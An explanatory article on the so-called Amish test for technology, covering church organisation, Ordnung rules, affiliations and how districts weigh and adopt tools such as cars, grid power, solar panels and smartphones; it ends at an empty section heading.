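# The Amish test for technology: judging a tool by the dependence it creates

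## Who the Amish are and how their churches are organised

The Amish are Christians, nearly all of them in the United States and Canada, who travel by horse and buggy, dress plainly and limit the technology they own. They do not oppose technology in general, but each church decides as a group which tools its members may own and use. Outsiders often sum up this practice as one question, whether a tool creates dependence, and call it "the Amish test". No Amish church has adopted an official test, and nobody could impose one on all the Amish, because they have no authority above the local congregation.

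### Origins and numbers

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, radicals of the Protestant Reformation who began rebaptising one another in Zurich in January 1525. They held that baptism should mark an adult's decision to follow Jesus and that the church should be a voluntary body, free of government oversight. Infant baptism also put children into the state's records, so refusing it was a civil offence as well as a religious one. Authorities executed as many as 2,500 Anabaptists in the movement's first century, according to *Anabaptists*, a reference page from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. In 1693 the Alsatian preacher Jakob Ammann broke with the other Anabaptists, by then widely known as Mennonites, because he thought them too worldly and too lax about avoiding expelled members. His followers became the Amish. The first documented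 Amish families reached Pennsylvania in the 1730s, and the last congregation in Europe merged with its Mennonite neighbours in 1937. In America, ministers met between 1862 and 1878 but failed to reconcile traditional and progressive congregations. The traditionalists became the Old Order Amish, and most of the progressives eventually joined the Mennonites.

The newest estimate, from the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, is 421,200 Amish adults and children in North America as of June 2026, in 3,285 congregations. The population doubles about every 20 years, so the figure of 380,000 in WYSU's 2024 radio report *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy* is already well out of date. Nearly all the growth comes from large families whose children mostly stay Amish.

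These figures are estimates that researchers piece together from an Amish almanac, settlement directories, letters in Amish newspapers and local informants, so one year's change in one place can mislead. The estimated population of the area around Holmes County, Ohio, fell by 265 between 2025 and 2026, even though the area gained ten congregations. The website Amish America suggests in *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) that a change in counting may be part of the explanation.

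The Young Center's count of the Amish includes only groups that use horse-and-buggy transport, so it excludes the Beachy Amish, who split off in 1927 and took up cars and electricity within a year. A congregation that accepts the car is therefore no longer counted, and anyone who treats Amish growth as evidence about Amish rules has to allow for that.

Amish people live in areas called settlements, which may contain one congregation or hundreds. There are 728 settlements, and more than half have only one congregation. For the three largest, the Young Center's *Twelve Largest Amish Settlements, 2026* (2026) lists 45,575 people around Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 38,775 around Holmes County, Ohio, and 30,795 around Elkhart and LaGrange Counties, Indiana. Together, these three settlements hold a little over a quarter of all Amish people.

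### The church district

An Amish congregation is called a church district and usually consists of 20 to 40 households living near one another. The average district has about 128 people, according to the 2026 figures. The Amish worship in their homes every other week, so a district can grow only as large as a house will hold, and each family can expect to host about once a year. Everyone in a district knows everyone else, so other members will probably find out about a new appliance in someone's kitchen.

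Each district has a bishop, two or three ministers and a deacon, always men. The bishop conducts baptisms, weddings, communions and members' meetings. He and the ministers preach, and the deacon coordinates help for members in financial need. None of them has formal theological training or draws a salary, and they normally serve for life. According to the Young Center's *Leadership*, all members, including women, nominate candidates for these roles. Those with enough nominations (three is a common threshold) each pick a hymnbook from a set in which one book conceals a slip with a Bible verse. The man who finds the slip is ordained immediately, and the Amish believe God has chosen him. Leaders have considerable authority, but the members can silence one who breaks the rules, and major questions go to a vote of all baptised members. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*,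 a scholarly profile of the group, stresses that a district may consult the churches it is friendly with but must decide for itself. A national steering committee, which does not govern the churches, has dealt with the federal government since the 1960s, at first over the military draft.

A district's rules are called its *Ordnung*, a German word for order. The Ordnung is mostly unwritten, and members learn it by living under it. It requires some things and forbids others in dress, technology, leisure and many other areas. According to the Young Center's *Regulations*, Old Order churches forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, to take electricity from public power lines, to attend high school or college, to join the military or to initiate a divorce. Much of the rest varies by district. Members reaffirm their Ordnung before communion each spring and autumn.

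Baptism makes these rules binding. People raised Amish are not church members until they are baptised, most often between 18 and 22, when they vow before God and the congregation to uphold the Ordnung for life. Before then, they are outside church discipline, and in the more progressive communities some teenagers buy cameras, radios or even cars and keep them at the homes of non-Amish neighbours. Someone who leaves before baptism faces no formal penalty.

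By contrast, a baptised member who breaks the Ordnung and refuses to confess is first put on temporary probation. Leaders and fellow members usually try many times to reconcile with the person. If that fails, the leaders may recommend excommunication, and the members vote on it. Shunning typically follows. Its form varies widely between communities and even families, but the Young Center's *Church Discipline* describes a common core: members may not accept rides or goods from the excommunicated person or sit with them at meals. Conversation does not necessarily stop. Excommunicated people can always return if they confess and change their behaviour, but some never do, and the estrangement from family can last a lifetime.

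This makes an Amish limit on telephones, for example, different from a personal resolution to spend less time on the phone. Members have promised to follow the limit in front of people they will keep meeting every other Sunday, and those people can enforce it.

### Separation and yielding

Two religious ideas lie behind the technology rules. One is separation from the world. Early persecution convinced Anabaptists that the true church would always be a minority, and the Amish still take literally the biblical command to be in the world but not of it. They call everyone else "English". Separation explains why their rules can look inconsistent to a visitor. Most communities use batteries and diesel engines, and some allow solar power, but they refuse to connect their houses to the public grid. The aim is to stay separate, and a modern machine can be compatible with that.

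The other idea is *Gelassenheit*, a German word for surrendering one's own will to a higher authority. Amish people describe this as "giving themselves up" to the church. The Young Center's *Communal Values* describes it as including submission to God and to other people, contentment and a calm spirit, and contrasts it with individualism that puts self-interest first. Churches apply this idea when they forbid jewellery and personal photographs as sources of pride. The welfare of the community comes before the rights and choices of the individual, and the group's accumulated wisdom comes before one person's opinion. *Gelassenheit* also supports a definite hierarchy. Children are to obey their parents, wives their husbands, and members their leaders, so the Amish do not make collective decisions as equals, even if every baptised member has a vote.

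Gelassenheit leads the Amish to consider how a tool affects the bond between its owner and everyone else. In a December 2025 interview reported in *Amish History in Pennsylvania* (Tabb, 2025), the historian Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center, said that the Amish do not think technology is evil but see a threat in technologies that encourage individual autonomy, and that the privately owned car is the standard example.

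### Six affiliations, or forty

Districts with similar rules recognise one another. Their ministers preach in each other's services and their young people may marry each other. A group of such districts is called an affiliation, and scholars disagree about how many there are. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Nolt counted more than forty in their 2013 book *The Amish*, defining an affiliation as two or more districts with similar rules and at least twenty years of shared history. Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?*, argued for six, plus a few groups outside them. His main objection was that the longer list confuses affiliations with settlements. It separates churches in Indiana, Illinois and Missouri, partly over details such as the pattern of their buggies, even though they are in full fellowship with one another. Under the twenty-year rule, all of the roughly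 500 settlements that existed at the time could have qualified as affiliations by 2036.

Petrovich seems right that fellowship is the better criterion, since it is the one the Amish themselves use. His six groups, from the most restrictive to the least, are these:

| Affiliation | A technology rule that marks it | Who faces shunning for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Swartzentruber | Members may hire a car and driver only in an emergency | Anyone who leaves, whatever church they join |
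| Kenton | No pressurised lanterns and no travelling to work by car | Anyone who joins a district the church considers too permissive |
| Andy Weaver | Districts rarely tolerate generators or mobile phones | Anyone who joins a non-Amish or New New Order church |
| Old Order mainstream | Most districts accept generators, and some permit mobile phones | In most districts, only those who do not join another nonconforming Anabaptist church |
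| New Order traditional | Some districts allow power from the public line but forbid mobile phones and computers | Rarely anyone who joins another Anabaptist church |
| New New Order | Districts permit computers and smartphones with internet access | Rarely anyone who changes church |

All six forbid members to own or drive cars, but the labels are otherwise only a rough guide to what a family may own, because the rules also depend on the district. By Petrovich's count, about four-fifths of the districts in the five largest settlements belonged to the Old Order mainstream. That affiliation included churches in Missouri that banned electrical generators and fax machines, and districts around Shipshewana, Indiana, that permitted smartphones. Since a smartphone is a personal computer, the usual list of Old Order prohibitions no longer describes every Old Order district.

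An Amish group can be more permissive than another in some ways and stricter in others. A New Order household may have mains electricity but no mobile phone, while an Old Order neighbour has a mobile phone but no mains electricity. The New Order churches, which Amish America's *New Order Amish vs. Old Order* puts at about 3% of the Amish population, are also stricter than most about tobacco, alcohol and courtship. They separated from the Old Order largely over those matters and whether a believer can be sure of salvation.

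Amish groups also differ in their reasons for restricting technology, which limits how well any single "test" can describe them. Swartzentruber members believe that the more modern technology they deny themselves, the closer they are to God, so they have little reason to ask whether a particular device creates dependence. The Andy Weaver churches also keep technology to a minimum, but they do not believe that having less of it brings a community nearer to God. The idea of judging each tool by its effects on the community fits the mainstream Amish, and the groups on either side of them, much better than it fits the Swartzentrubers.

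Disputes over technology have split Amish churches. In 1909 the Swiss Amish of Allen County, Indiana, divided over steam engines and grain binders. More often, technology was one of several grievances. The Swartzentrubers left the other Ohio churches in the 1910s chiefly because they wanted to shun anyone who moved to a more liberal congregation, though Petrovich also sees resistance to technological change in the dispute.

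### From farms to shops, building crews and factories

Until the 1960s most Amish people lived on small mixed farms with a dozen cows and some chickens. According to the Young Center's *Occupations*, the move into other work is the biggest change in Amish society in the last century.

The best recent figures on Amish occupations come from Holmes County, where Joseph Donnermeyer and Henry Troyer sampled one in five households from the 2025 settlement directory. According to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community*, which summarises their 2026 study, 11.4% of household heads who listed an occupation worked in agriculture. In the 1965 directory, 71% of men were farmers or farm labourers. Now 33.7% of men work in carpentry or construction. Most bishops, who guide their districts' discussions about tools, also earn their living outside farming; only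 19.5% gave an agricultural occupation.

The share of Amish men who farm varies by settlement, from 5.5% around Geauga County, Ohio, to about 15% in Elkhart-LaGrange and 41% in Lancaster County. The Lancaster figure is probably somewhat high for today, since *A Demographic Profile of the Greater Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, Amish* (Donnermeyer, 2023) used a 2015 directory. Donnermeyer also compared the settlement with records going back to the 1890s and found significant changes only in infant mortality and men's occupations. Family size and the other features he tracked changed only slightly.

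*Beyond the Barn*, an April 2026 report in the McDowell News, states that most Amish now work off the farm. It draws on Young Center material and Nolt's statements, but includes no new survey and gives no percentage for the Amish as a whole. The claim is very likely true given the settlement figures, though Nolt notes that farming is still the majority occupation in a few settlements.

Nolt told WYSU that from the 1980s a growing population strained the supply of land, land prices rose, and small farms became harder to live on. Many families turned to small businesses. Most of these have fewer than ten employees and most make wood products, though the largest have annual sales of more than five million dollars. Construction crews travel long distances to build for non-Amish customers. In northern Indiana, many Amish men work for non-Amish employers in factories that assemble recreational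 vehicles.

Amish businesses deal with the outside market in different ways. Troyer's Rope Company, a New Order firm in Pennsylvania, began in 1977 with a teacher's rope-twisting machine in an Amish schoolroom. It now uses telephones and electrically powered machines, and makes over 1.4 million feet of rope a month for about 3,000 wholesale accounts. Chupp's Country Cupboard, a variety store near the same town, does not advertise, sell online or run its own website, but still gets most of its trade from non-Amish customers.

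Amish farmers can look to their grandparents and great-grandparents for guidance on how to work. But Nolt said in the McDowell News report that there is "no accumulated tradition or inherited wisdom on how to be an Amish ...", and in trades like that the industry determines more of how the work is done.

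## What the test asks: dependence on what, and on whom

The best-known versions of the Amish test come from outsiders who visited the Amish. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, gave one around 2009 in *Amish Hackers*, an essay on his website The Technium. He wrote that Old Order Amish people will call a taxi, but will not get a licence, buy a car, pay for insurance and "become dependent on the automobile and the industrial-car complex". Rheingold (1999) had already used the word "dependence" in *Look Who's Talking*, an article that Kelly commissioned for *Wired*. The article gave three examples of things that start people talking in an Amish community, only the second of which was about dependence: a home telephone that interferes with visiting, an electrical connection that fosters "unthinking dependence on the outside world", and a new pickup truck that raises its owner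 above the neighbours.

*Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) gave the idea a more political form. Lindsay Ems, a media researcher who interviewed Amish business owners in Indiana, wrote that the Amish ask whether a technology will create a link through which companies and governments can break the ties that hold small communities together. She wrote this at the start of her literature review and did not attribute it to anyone she interviewed. Her later paper *Critical Making*, which draws on interviews with 34 Amish business and church leaders, offers more support. The leaders told her that going without certain technologies together made their members less susceptible to corporate and government ideologies such as individualism and conspicuous consumption. Some of the emphasis on corporate power is probably Ems's own, since *Virtually Amish* (Ems, 2021) takes much of its vocabulary from Shoshana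 Zuboff, a critic of the large internet companies.

Steven Nolt appears to hold the opposite view. In *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), he wrote that the main danger Amish churches see in technology is that it makes individuals self-reliant. He uses this to explain the Amish distinction between access and ownership. A shopkeeper may lease a building with electric lights but not install them in her own home, and a man may hire a driver but not own a car. People who give up ownership also give up control and become indebted to someone else, so on this reading the Amish want more dependence, as long as it is on other people.

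Kelly's and Nolt's accounts fit together because each describes half of the same exchange. Someone who buys a car begins to rely on a manufacturer, an insurer and a licensing office, and stops relying on the people next door. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher, gave an example in a 2018 interview with Quartz. A family that keeps no chickens and runs out of eggs would need half a day to reach a shop by buggy, so it asks a neighbour. With a car, the trip takes half an hour, so the family no longer needs to ask.

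Kelly and Ems also recognised the half that Nolt stresses, which the popular formula leaves out. In Kelly's list of Amish criteria, a technology must strengthen family and community and keep the outside world at a distance. Ems wrote in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that Amish arrangements make people's dependence on nature and on each other tangible.

The fit isn't perfect, because the hired driver is not Amish and the shopkeeper's landlord may not be either. Nolt's point therefore can't be only that church members should need one another. Ems described a similar case in northern Indiana, where a conservative shop owner paid a local printing company to send emails for him, so that he and an outside firm he trusted continued to depend on each other. In all these cases, unlike with an electricity company, the user has to go through a particular person, who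 could refuse. The Amish seem to care whether they know the person they depend on, as well as whether that person is Amish.

### Four meanings of dependence

"Dependence" can mean at least four things in these accounts: outside dependence, loss of mutual dependence, compulsion and competitive necessity. These categories come from analyzing what the Amish and their observers have said, and no Amish church teaches them. The Amish speakers often gave several reasons at once when explaining why they refused a car or a power line.

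Outside dependence is reliance on companies, governments or networks that the community does not control. A woodworker in Lancaster County generated his own electricity but would not connect to the public line. He told Rheingold that a connection would make too many things too easy, and that people would soon plug in radios and televisions, which would be "like a hot line to the modern world". Generating his own power limited how much he used, because the generator needed maintenance and diesel fuel, which he hauled from town by buggy, and his batteries ran down.

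The woodworker, who bought diesel, worried much less about having a supplier than about what a connection would bring in. Kelly found Amish farmers using chemical fertilisers, pesticides and disposable nappies, and enthusiastic about genetically modified corn. The corn resists an insect that topples the stalks, and fallen stalks are a particular nuisance to farmers who harvest partly by hand. The new seed let families keep their old, debt-free machinery instead of buying a modern harvester. They welcomed it even though it made them depend on a distant company. Outside dependence therefore seems to count against a tool mainly when it brings in outside influence or takes decisions away from the community.

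Credit cards failed the test. According to Kelly, some Amish acquired them, presumably for business at first, and some farmers overspent and fell into debt at crippling interest rates. Their families had to help them recover, and after a trial period the church leaders ruled against the cards. The cardholders had become dependent on a lender, and other members bore some of the cost.

Mutual dependence is members' reliance on one another, and a tool can weaken it without anyone intending to. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why his people did not use cars, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names. Wetmore admitted that he did not, and the man pointed out that someone who drives past with the windows closed never has to talk to them. When people need each other less, they exchange less practical help, like the borrowed eggs, and have fewer occasions to meet.

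Compulsion is difficulty in stopping even when the user wants to stop. An Amish man told Kelly, "If I had a TV, I'd watch it," though that may be only ordinary temptation. A clearer statement comes from a 2014 talk in the Lancaster settlement, which Nolt summarised from the speaker's handwritten notes. Parents had asked a businessman who had given up his work mobile phone to speak to teenagers and young adults about phones with internet access. He told them that nothing on the internet was new to human beings, but that a pocket-sized device made compulsive behaviour much easier to develop. He did not think it would help to tell them to make good choices, because he believed that individuals cannot consistently choose well on their own and that a private screen hides their choices from anyone who might advise them. He thought compulsion came partly from isolation, so the remedy had to involve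 other people.

Competitive necessity arises when a person or business cannot earn a living without a tool because rivals and customers use it. A businessman in northern Indiana who travelled to supervise building sites told Ems that customers now expect information immediately: "If they can't reach you, they'll go somewhere else." Suppliers apply the same pressure. A 28-year-old machine shop owner in southern Indiana who did not use computers could no longer look up new part numbers because his suppliers had stopped printing catalogues. He got the numbers by fax and kept an old catalogue for older parts. An engine repair shop's dealers stopped accepting faxed orders, so the owner now faxes his orders to a printing company, which places them online for a small fee.

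Governments can also make a tool necessary. Rheingold reported that Pennsylvania refused to certify Amish milk unless farmers stirred it mechanically and refrigerated it. Amish farmers installed the equipment and ran it on batteries or propane. Wetmore told Quartz that some communities facing such rules left the milk market and made cheese instead.

Dependence on outsiders, isolation and compulsion are reasons to refuse a tool, but the need to compete is a reason to accept one. A church district cannot remove that need by refusing the tool, because the need comes from what other people have already adopted. A district that asks whether a tool will create dependence may find that its members already depend on it for their income.

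### A car, a power line, solar panels and a smartphone

These ratings are rough judgements for a mainstream Amish household, and different districts would dispute some of them.

| Technology | Outside dependence | Loss of mutual dependence | Compulsion | Competitive necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned car | High | High | Low | High for transport, low for ownership |
| Grid electricity | High | Indirect, through appliances | Indirect, through appliances | High for power, usually low for the grid |
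| Solar panels with batteries | Low after purchase | Low | Low, but rises with capacity | Low |
| Smartphone | High | High, with some gains | High | High for calls, lower for other functions |

Owning a car creates a lot of outside dependence, for the reasons Kelly gives, because the owner needs the licence, the insurance and the industry behind them. The stronger argument is that the car weakens mutual dependence, and Amish people make this argument themselves. Nolt quotes a 1992 book from Pathway Publishers in Ontario, according to which using a car is hardly wrong in itself, but using it freely sends family members off in all directions to lead separate lives. Kelly wrote that when cars first appeared, the Amish saw drivers going to other towns to shop and sightsee instead of visiting relatives or the sick on Sundays. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) makes a similar point, that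 the horse and buggy keeps a community anchored in one place.

The car rule has little to do with compulsion. The Amish reasons concern where drivers go and whom they leave behind, and nobody describes a person unable to stop driving. Cars are certainly tempting. An 18-year-old told Kelly that if the bishops ever let the church give up buggies, he knew exactly which car he would buy, a black Ford with a very large engine. As for competitive necessity, Amish builders and factory workers do have to travel to work, but a hired driver can take them in a van. A church can therefore forbid car ownership without much hardship, as long as somebody nearby still owns a car.

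Grid electricity creates a lot of outside dependence because a house on the public line relies on a utility for as long as it stays connected. Kelly added that wires from a generator in town tied Amish homes more closely to the town's rhythms and policies.

 

An unlimited supply of electricity in every room, he wrote, shows that the household is ready to plug in anything, so it has already decided to accept new devices. The Amish prefer to decide first whether a device is worth having and then find a way to power it, such as batteries for a clock, naphtha gas for a lamp, or propane for a refrigerator. Having to arrange power for each new appliance gives people time to object, whereas in a house with sockets an appliance can be in use before anyone has discussed it.

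Grid power affects mutual dependence and compulsion indirectly. It makes it easy to have a television, which may keep neighbours apart. Other kinds of power rule out some devices. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises Wetmore's research, quotes a minister who joked that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. Compressed air does run saws and sanders, and Kelly visited a furniture factory where it drove every machine. Most workshops can therefore compete without grid power, although Ems found at least one Amish business that had connected to the grid.

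Solar panels give a household electricity without connecting it to the utility. Donald Kraybill compared using them to tapping into "God's grid" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amish turn to solar power for electricity* (2008), and Anabaptist World's *Amish embrace solar power* explains that churches can permit standalone systems because they are off the grid. Outside manufacturers usually make the panels and batteries, so the household still depends on them when it buys or replaces the equipment. A business has little need of solar power to stay competitive, since diesel and compressed air can do many of the same jobs.

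Solar panels are a difficult case for Nolt's account. A family that makes its own electricity is more self-reliant than one that buys it, so if self-reliance were the only danger, churches should be suspicious of panels. Yet many accept them. One possible reply is that the grid never made neighbours need each other, so a family loses no mutual dependence by using panels. That is a fair reason to think panels do little harm to mutual dependence, but it does not explain why churches prefer them to the grid. To explain that preference, the account must include the Amish wish to stay separate from the world as a distinct reason.

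The objection that a power source can settle later choices also applies partly to solar panels. Kelly expected solar electricity to spread slowly from jobs such as pumping water into the rest of the household. A bishop in northern Indiana told Ems that people there used it to charge buggy lights, flashlights and mobile phones. With an inverter, which converts battery power into the current that ordinary appliances use, a solar system could also run a television or a computer. A large enough system with an inverter gives a house nearly everything the grid would, limited mainly by how long the batteries last.

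For decades, a visible wire was a fairly good sign that a home had an outside connection. Wireless devices have made that sign unreliable, so a smartphone's dependence on the outside is easy to miss. A buggy maker told Kelly that if churches accepted mobile phones, "there won't be wires running down the street to our homes". He was right about the wires, but a mobile phone still needs a company's network, and a smartphone also brings in the internet.

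Smartphones also rate high on loss of mutual dependence and on compulsion, for the reasons the Lancaster businessman gave in 2014. Another man complained to Kelly that phones and pagers bring "messages rather than conversations". But phones can also help maintain family ties. Kelly reported that Amish women welcomed mobile phones because they could keep in touch with relatives who lived too far away to visit by buggy.

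Whether a man needs a phone depends on his trade. Four of the five men in Ems's 2014 article had mobile phones. The fifth repaired motors for recreational vehicles and got all his work through local dealers, so he didn't need one. The others might have needed only a phone that made calls. The Indiana bishop saw no problem with a plain mobile phone for work, but called a smartphone with a camera and internet access "more of a toy and less of a tool for work". That distinction becomes harder to maintain as suppliers move their ordering online.

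The ratings alone do not predict the rules. An owned car and a smartphone both rate high on outside dependence and loss of mutual dependence, and the smartphone rates worse on compulsion. Yet all six of Petrovich's affiliations forbid members to own cars, while some districts permit smartphones. This is probably partly because a hired van meets most of a business's need for a car, while the substitutes for a smartphone are more awkward. The car also has a symbolic importance that the phone lacks. Wetmore told Quartz that a community that accepts the car or the television is no longer Amish.

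### Other summaries of the Amish approach

*Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007) describes a test broader than dependence. It argues that the Amish require every technology to reinforce their tradition, culture and religion, not merely conform to them. They choose tools that promote humility, equality and simplicity, and they deliberately use tools that set them apart from outsiders. These criteria account for rules that dependence cannot explain. Some districts forbid buttons because they see them as a sign of pride, though fastening a coat with pins does not reduce anyone's dependence. Buggies are fairly uniform and all travel at about 10 or 12 miles an hour, so they give a wealthy member little chance to show off.

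However, the requirement that every tool must reinforce Amish values seems too strong. A minister whom Wetmore quotes said that his church tries to find out how inventions will "affect us as a people, as a community, as a church", and is wary if the effect is bad, which is a test for harm. Michigan Public (2013) similarly reported that the big question for an Amish business owner was whether a technology would hurt the Amish way of life. Kraybill told Rheingold that gas barbecues bring families together, but disposable nappies don't obviously reinforce any Amish value.

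Another weakness of Wetmore's version is that almost any decision can look like a defence of values after the fact. The dependence question is narrower, so a case such as the genetically modified corn can show where it goes wrong. Rheingold's version, which he attributed to the bishops, is also fairly specific: "Does it bring us together, or draw us apart?" It covers mutual dependence well but explains less well why a church would refuse a power line and accept a generator.

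In *Kevin Kelly and the Amish*, Cal Newport, who writes about work and technology, turned the practice into advice for individuals. He proposed that people start with what they value most and work backwards to ask whether a tool does more harm than good. He thought the method could work for people who aren't Amish if they replaced Amish values with their own and the bishops' decree with honest self-assessment. Kelly, whose 2010 book Newport relied on, had said he did not know whether it could work, and had stressed that the Amish make these choices as a community.

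Newport's advice may well be useful, but it leaves people to choose on their own, without the say for neighbours that the Lancaster businessman considered essential. He had told his audience that people cannot consistently choose well alone. Newport's method can help someone who has noticed a compulsion and can act on it, but it does little about competitive necessity, because one person's values do not change what customers expect.

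In November 2025, The Spectator's *What the Amish can teach us about tech* stated that Amish elders often test a device over a set period, and that the whole process rests on the question "What is this tool for and what does it make us become?" The writer, a London restaurant owner, gave no source. The second half of the question resembles something an Amish man told Rheingold in the 1990s, that his people were concerned about "what kind of person you become when you use it". The article says the question is meant to examine self-reliance, family unity and social cohesion, among other things, and treats all three as worth protecting. Nolt's account of self-reliance is nearly the opposite for individuals. A community may want to rely less on outsiders so that its members go on relying on each other.

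Newport and the Spectator article report no fieldwork, so they aren't evidence of what the Amish do. Kelly made several visits, and Rheingold toured Lancaster County one summer with a guide who had Amish contacts. Both are useful for what Amish people told them but less reliable on history. Rheingold, for example, says the bishops were judging the car in the 1960s, although the Beachy Amish had taken up cars by 1928. Wetmore studied the Amish as a researcher and spoke with them.

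Nolt and Ems provide the best evidence. Nolt had studied the Amish for more than twenty years by 2015, and his article draws on interviews in Illinois and Pennsylvania and on the notes for the Lancaster talk. Ems's 2014 article draws on interviews with only five men, four of whom she met through the fifth, but her research grew to thirty-five interviews, according to a 2023 review of her book *Virtually Amish*. Her interviewees were business owners and church leaders in Indiana. Business owners are likely to feel the need to compete more sharply than other members, so her work is a better guide to that pressure than to how a household without a business would weigh the same tools.

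## How a church district decides on a new tool

No Amish body meets to approve or reject inventions. In 2013 an Old Order man from Lancaster County gave a talk on how his church's rules change. "Well there is no exact way," he said, according to the text in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*. He said change starts with ordinary members and "slides in incrementally", often by default. Still, close observers of Amish churches describe similar sequences of events, starting with one member who has a practical problem.

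### From first use to the review before communion

Sometimes a member asks before trying a new device. On The Technium, Kelly gave the example of an enthusiast he called Ivan, who tells his bishop that he would like to try one. The bishop agrees, on condition that Ivan gives it up if the church decides it is not helping him or is hurting others. In one story Kelly heard, two ministers who worked as building contractors were the first to ask for mobile phones. The bishops were reluctant, and suggested that the phones stay in the hired drivers' vans while the community watched what happened.

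Members often adopt a new tool without asking the district. The Lancaster speaker said that individuals reacting to practical needs had set off the big changes in Amish work, with the church acting as a "governor or regulator". He admitted that the Amish sometimes "innovate and get away with whatever we can". In northern Indiana, Ems met a man whose shop had lost $200,000 because he and his five co-owners had priced their goods too low. He held office in his church, as did everyone Ems interviewed for that article, and he was not sure a computer was the right choice on religious grounds. But the owners decided among themselves and promptly installed a stock-control system on a computer without internet access.

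A trial with permission is much easier to end. Ivan has agreed to hand the device back, and his neighbours know he is only trying it. The shop's owners have made no such promise about their computer, and giving it up might bring back the losses. Kelly's account probably fits a gadget that one enthusiast wants better than it fits equipment that a business now needs.

Leaders who learn of a new tool can question its owner or say nothing. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, they may also allow it temporarily before bringing it up for consideration. A bishop who ignores what Nolt calls "creeping innovation" gives it time to become normal.

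Meanwhile the neighbours watch and talk about how the tool might affect the community. Kidder and Hostetler had interviewed Amish people in Lancaster County, and Hostetler had grown up in an Amish family. According to their paper *Managing Ideologies* (1990), a church is wary of a product that would weaken the community's solidarity, cause tension within or between families, or open the community to "excessive dependence on outside institutions". It is especially likely to reject anything that might suddenly divide members into haves and have-nots. The concern about dependence was therefore published nine years before Rheingold's article, though only as one of several.

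A district can watch only for effects that people can see. People noticed overspending on credit cards because relatives had to help with the debts, but a private habit may trouble only the person who has it. Kelly wrote that the bishops worried about mobile phones partly because the phones were small enough to hide.

Ministers also consult those of other districts. In Lancaster County they meet twice a year to hear sermons and discuss the Ordnung. David Friedman, an economist and legal scholar who was then reading about the Amish for a book, described the bishops' meeting in a comment under his blog post *Are the Amish Anarchists?* (2011). He wrote that it has no formal authority but that the older bishops' opinions have considerable influence. He thought one could see the meeting as a step towards a layer of government above the congregation. A district may also wait to see how a technology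 affects the people next door.

A church that changes its rules too far may lose fellowship with neighbouring districts, and with it shared preaching and intermarriage. Nolt suggests that the wish to stay in fellowship steadies Amish churches as headquarters, budgets and professional staff steady other denominations. Rules still differ between churches. In January 2026, Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* reported, in a passage mostly about Holmes County, that roughly two-thirds of Amish churches allow electric bicycles. That figure is hard to believe for the Amish as a whole but plausible for that hilly and fairly progressive settlement, where a family may have to do without an electric bicycle even though people in the next district ride them every day.

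The formal step is a "counsel meeting", which each district holds twice a year, two weeks before communion. The leaders go over the Ordnung and ask the members whether they agree with it. The congregation must be united before it can take communion, so it has to deal with any dispute first. This gives a few determined objectors far more influence than they would have under majority rule, because they can delay the most important service of the season. It also gives everyone else a reason not to raise a divisive question until they know roughly how it will go.

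The meeting usually confirms existing rules. According to the Lancaster speaker, it rarely approves something new explicitly, and the ministers usually urge people to keep what they have. A district may also leave a rule vague. Nolt describes a church that reaffirms its ban on telephones in the home without settling how far from the house a shared telephone must stand. Members then try different distances. Some gradually become accepted, while in other cases, after months or even years, the church tells people to pull back.

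### Where the burden of proof lies

Nolt states that the burden of proof is always on change, and Kelly wrote that Old Order churches have their default set to "no". But in the same essay, Kelly contrasted the Amish with people who follow the precautionary principle, which forbids a new technology until someone shows that it is harmless. He wrote that the Amish let early adopters try a technology until the trial proves it harmful, which would put the burden on the objectors.

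Both descriptions can be right because they apply to different situations. If the Ordnung already forbids something, a member who wants it must persuade a congregation that requires unity, and a bishop can keep the ban in place by declining to discuss it. But delay helps a member who is already using a device that no rule covers. Nolt similarly observes that the review's focus on old customs leaves considerable room for tinkering in areas without much tradition.

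A lot depends on whether a new device counts as a version of something old. Builders who wanted mobile phones called them a variation on the business landline, which most churches already accepted, but their critics thought the resemblance was superficial. When people argue about how to classify a device, they are also partly deciding which side has to prove its case.

A church can still refuse a tool after its members have used it for years. But the longer the church waits, the more people have arranged their work around the tool, and the more they would have to change to give it up.

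### When a member refuses

If a member keeps a forbidden device, the ministers visit and ask him to "put away" the device. Most cases presumably end there, or with a confession. If he still refuses, he faces excommunication. Amish America describes this as the bishop's decision, while the Young Center describes a vote by the members, which fits better with what Nolt reports about church government. Someone who later confesses can usually return after about six weeks.

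An Amish man who had himself been excommunicated twice told Amish America that churches shun people "with great reluctance" and only when nothing else is left to do. Some former members remember it differently. In Columbia Union's *Amish to Adventist*, John and Delila Glick say their church caught John using power tools and a Bobcat, a small loader, to help a friend. The church shunned him, and several weeks later Delila asked the bishop to shun her too, because she felt the same way as her husband. This is only the couple's side of the quarrel, told in the magazine of the denomination they joined. If the account is accurate, John broke the rules while doing something they are meant to encourage, but a member's baptismal promise still applies when a forbidden machine brings neighbours together.

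In 1947, a dispute that began with a church's refusal to let a member own a car reached a civil court. Andrew Yoder, a farmer, had a daughter who needed regular care at a clinic 15 miles away, and his church allowed him to hire a car but not to own one. According to Church Discipline's *Andrew Yoder, shunning overturned by court* (2007), he left for a more liberal Mennonite church without completing a valid transfer, and his old church excommunicated him. Yoder sued the bishop and three other leaders over the shunning. Amish America's *1947* reports that he won $5,000 in damages and an injunction against the boycott, and that the bishop's farm went up for sale after the bishop refused to pay. The website calls the court's interference unusual. Congregations normally enforce their own rules with little risk of this, and a member who needs an exception has to persuade the people who made the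 rule.

### How much power the bishop has

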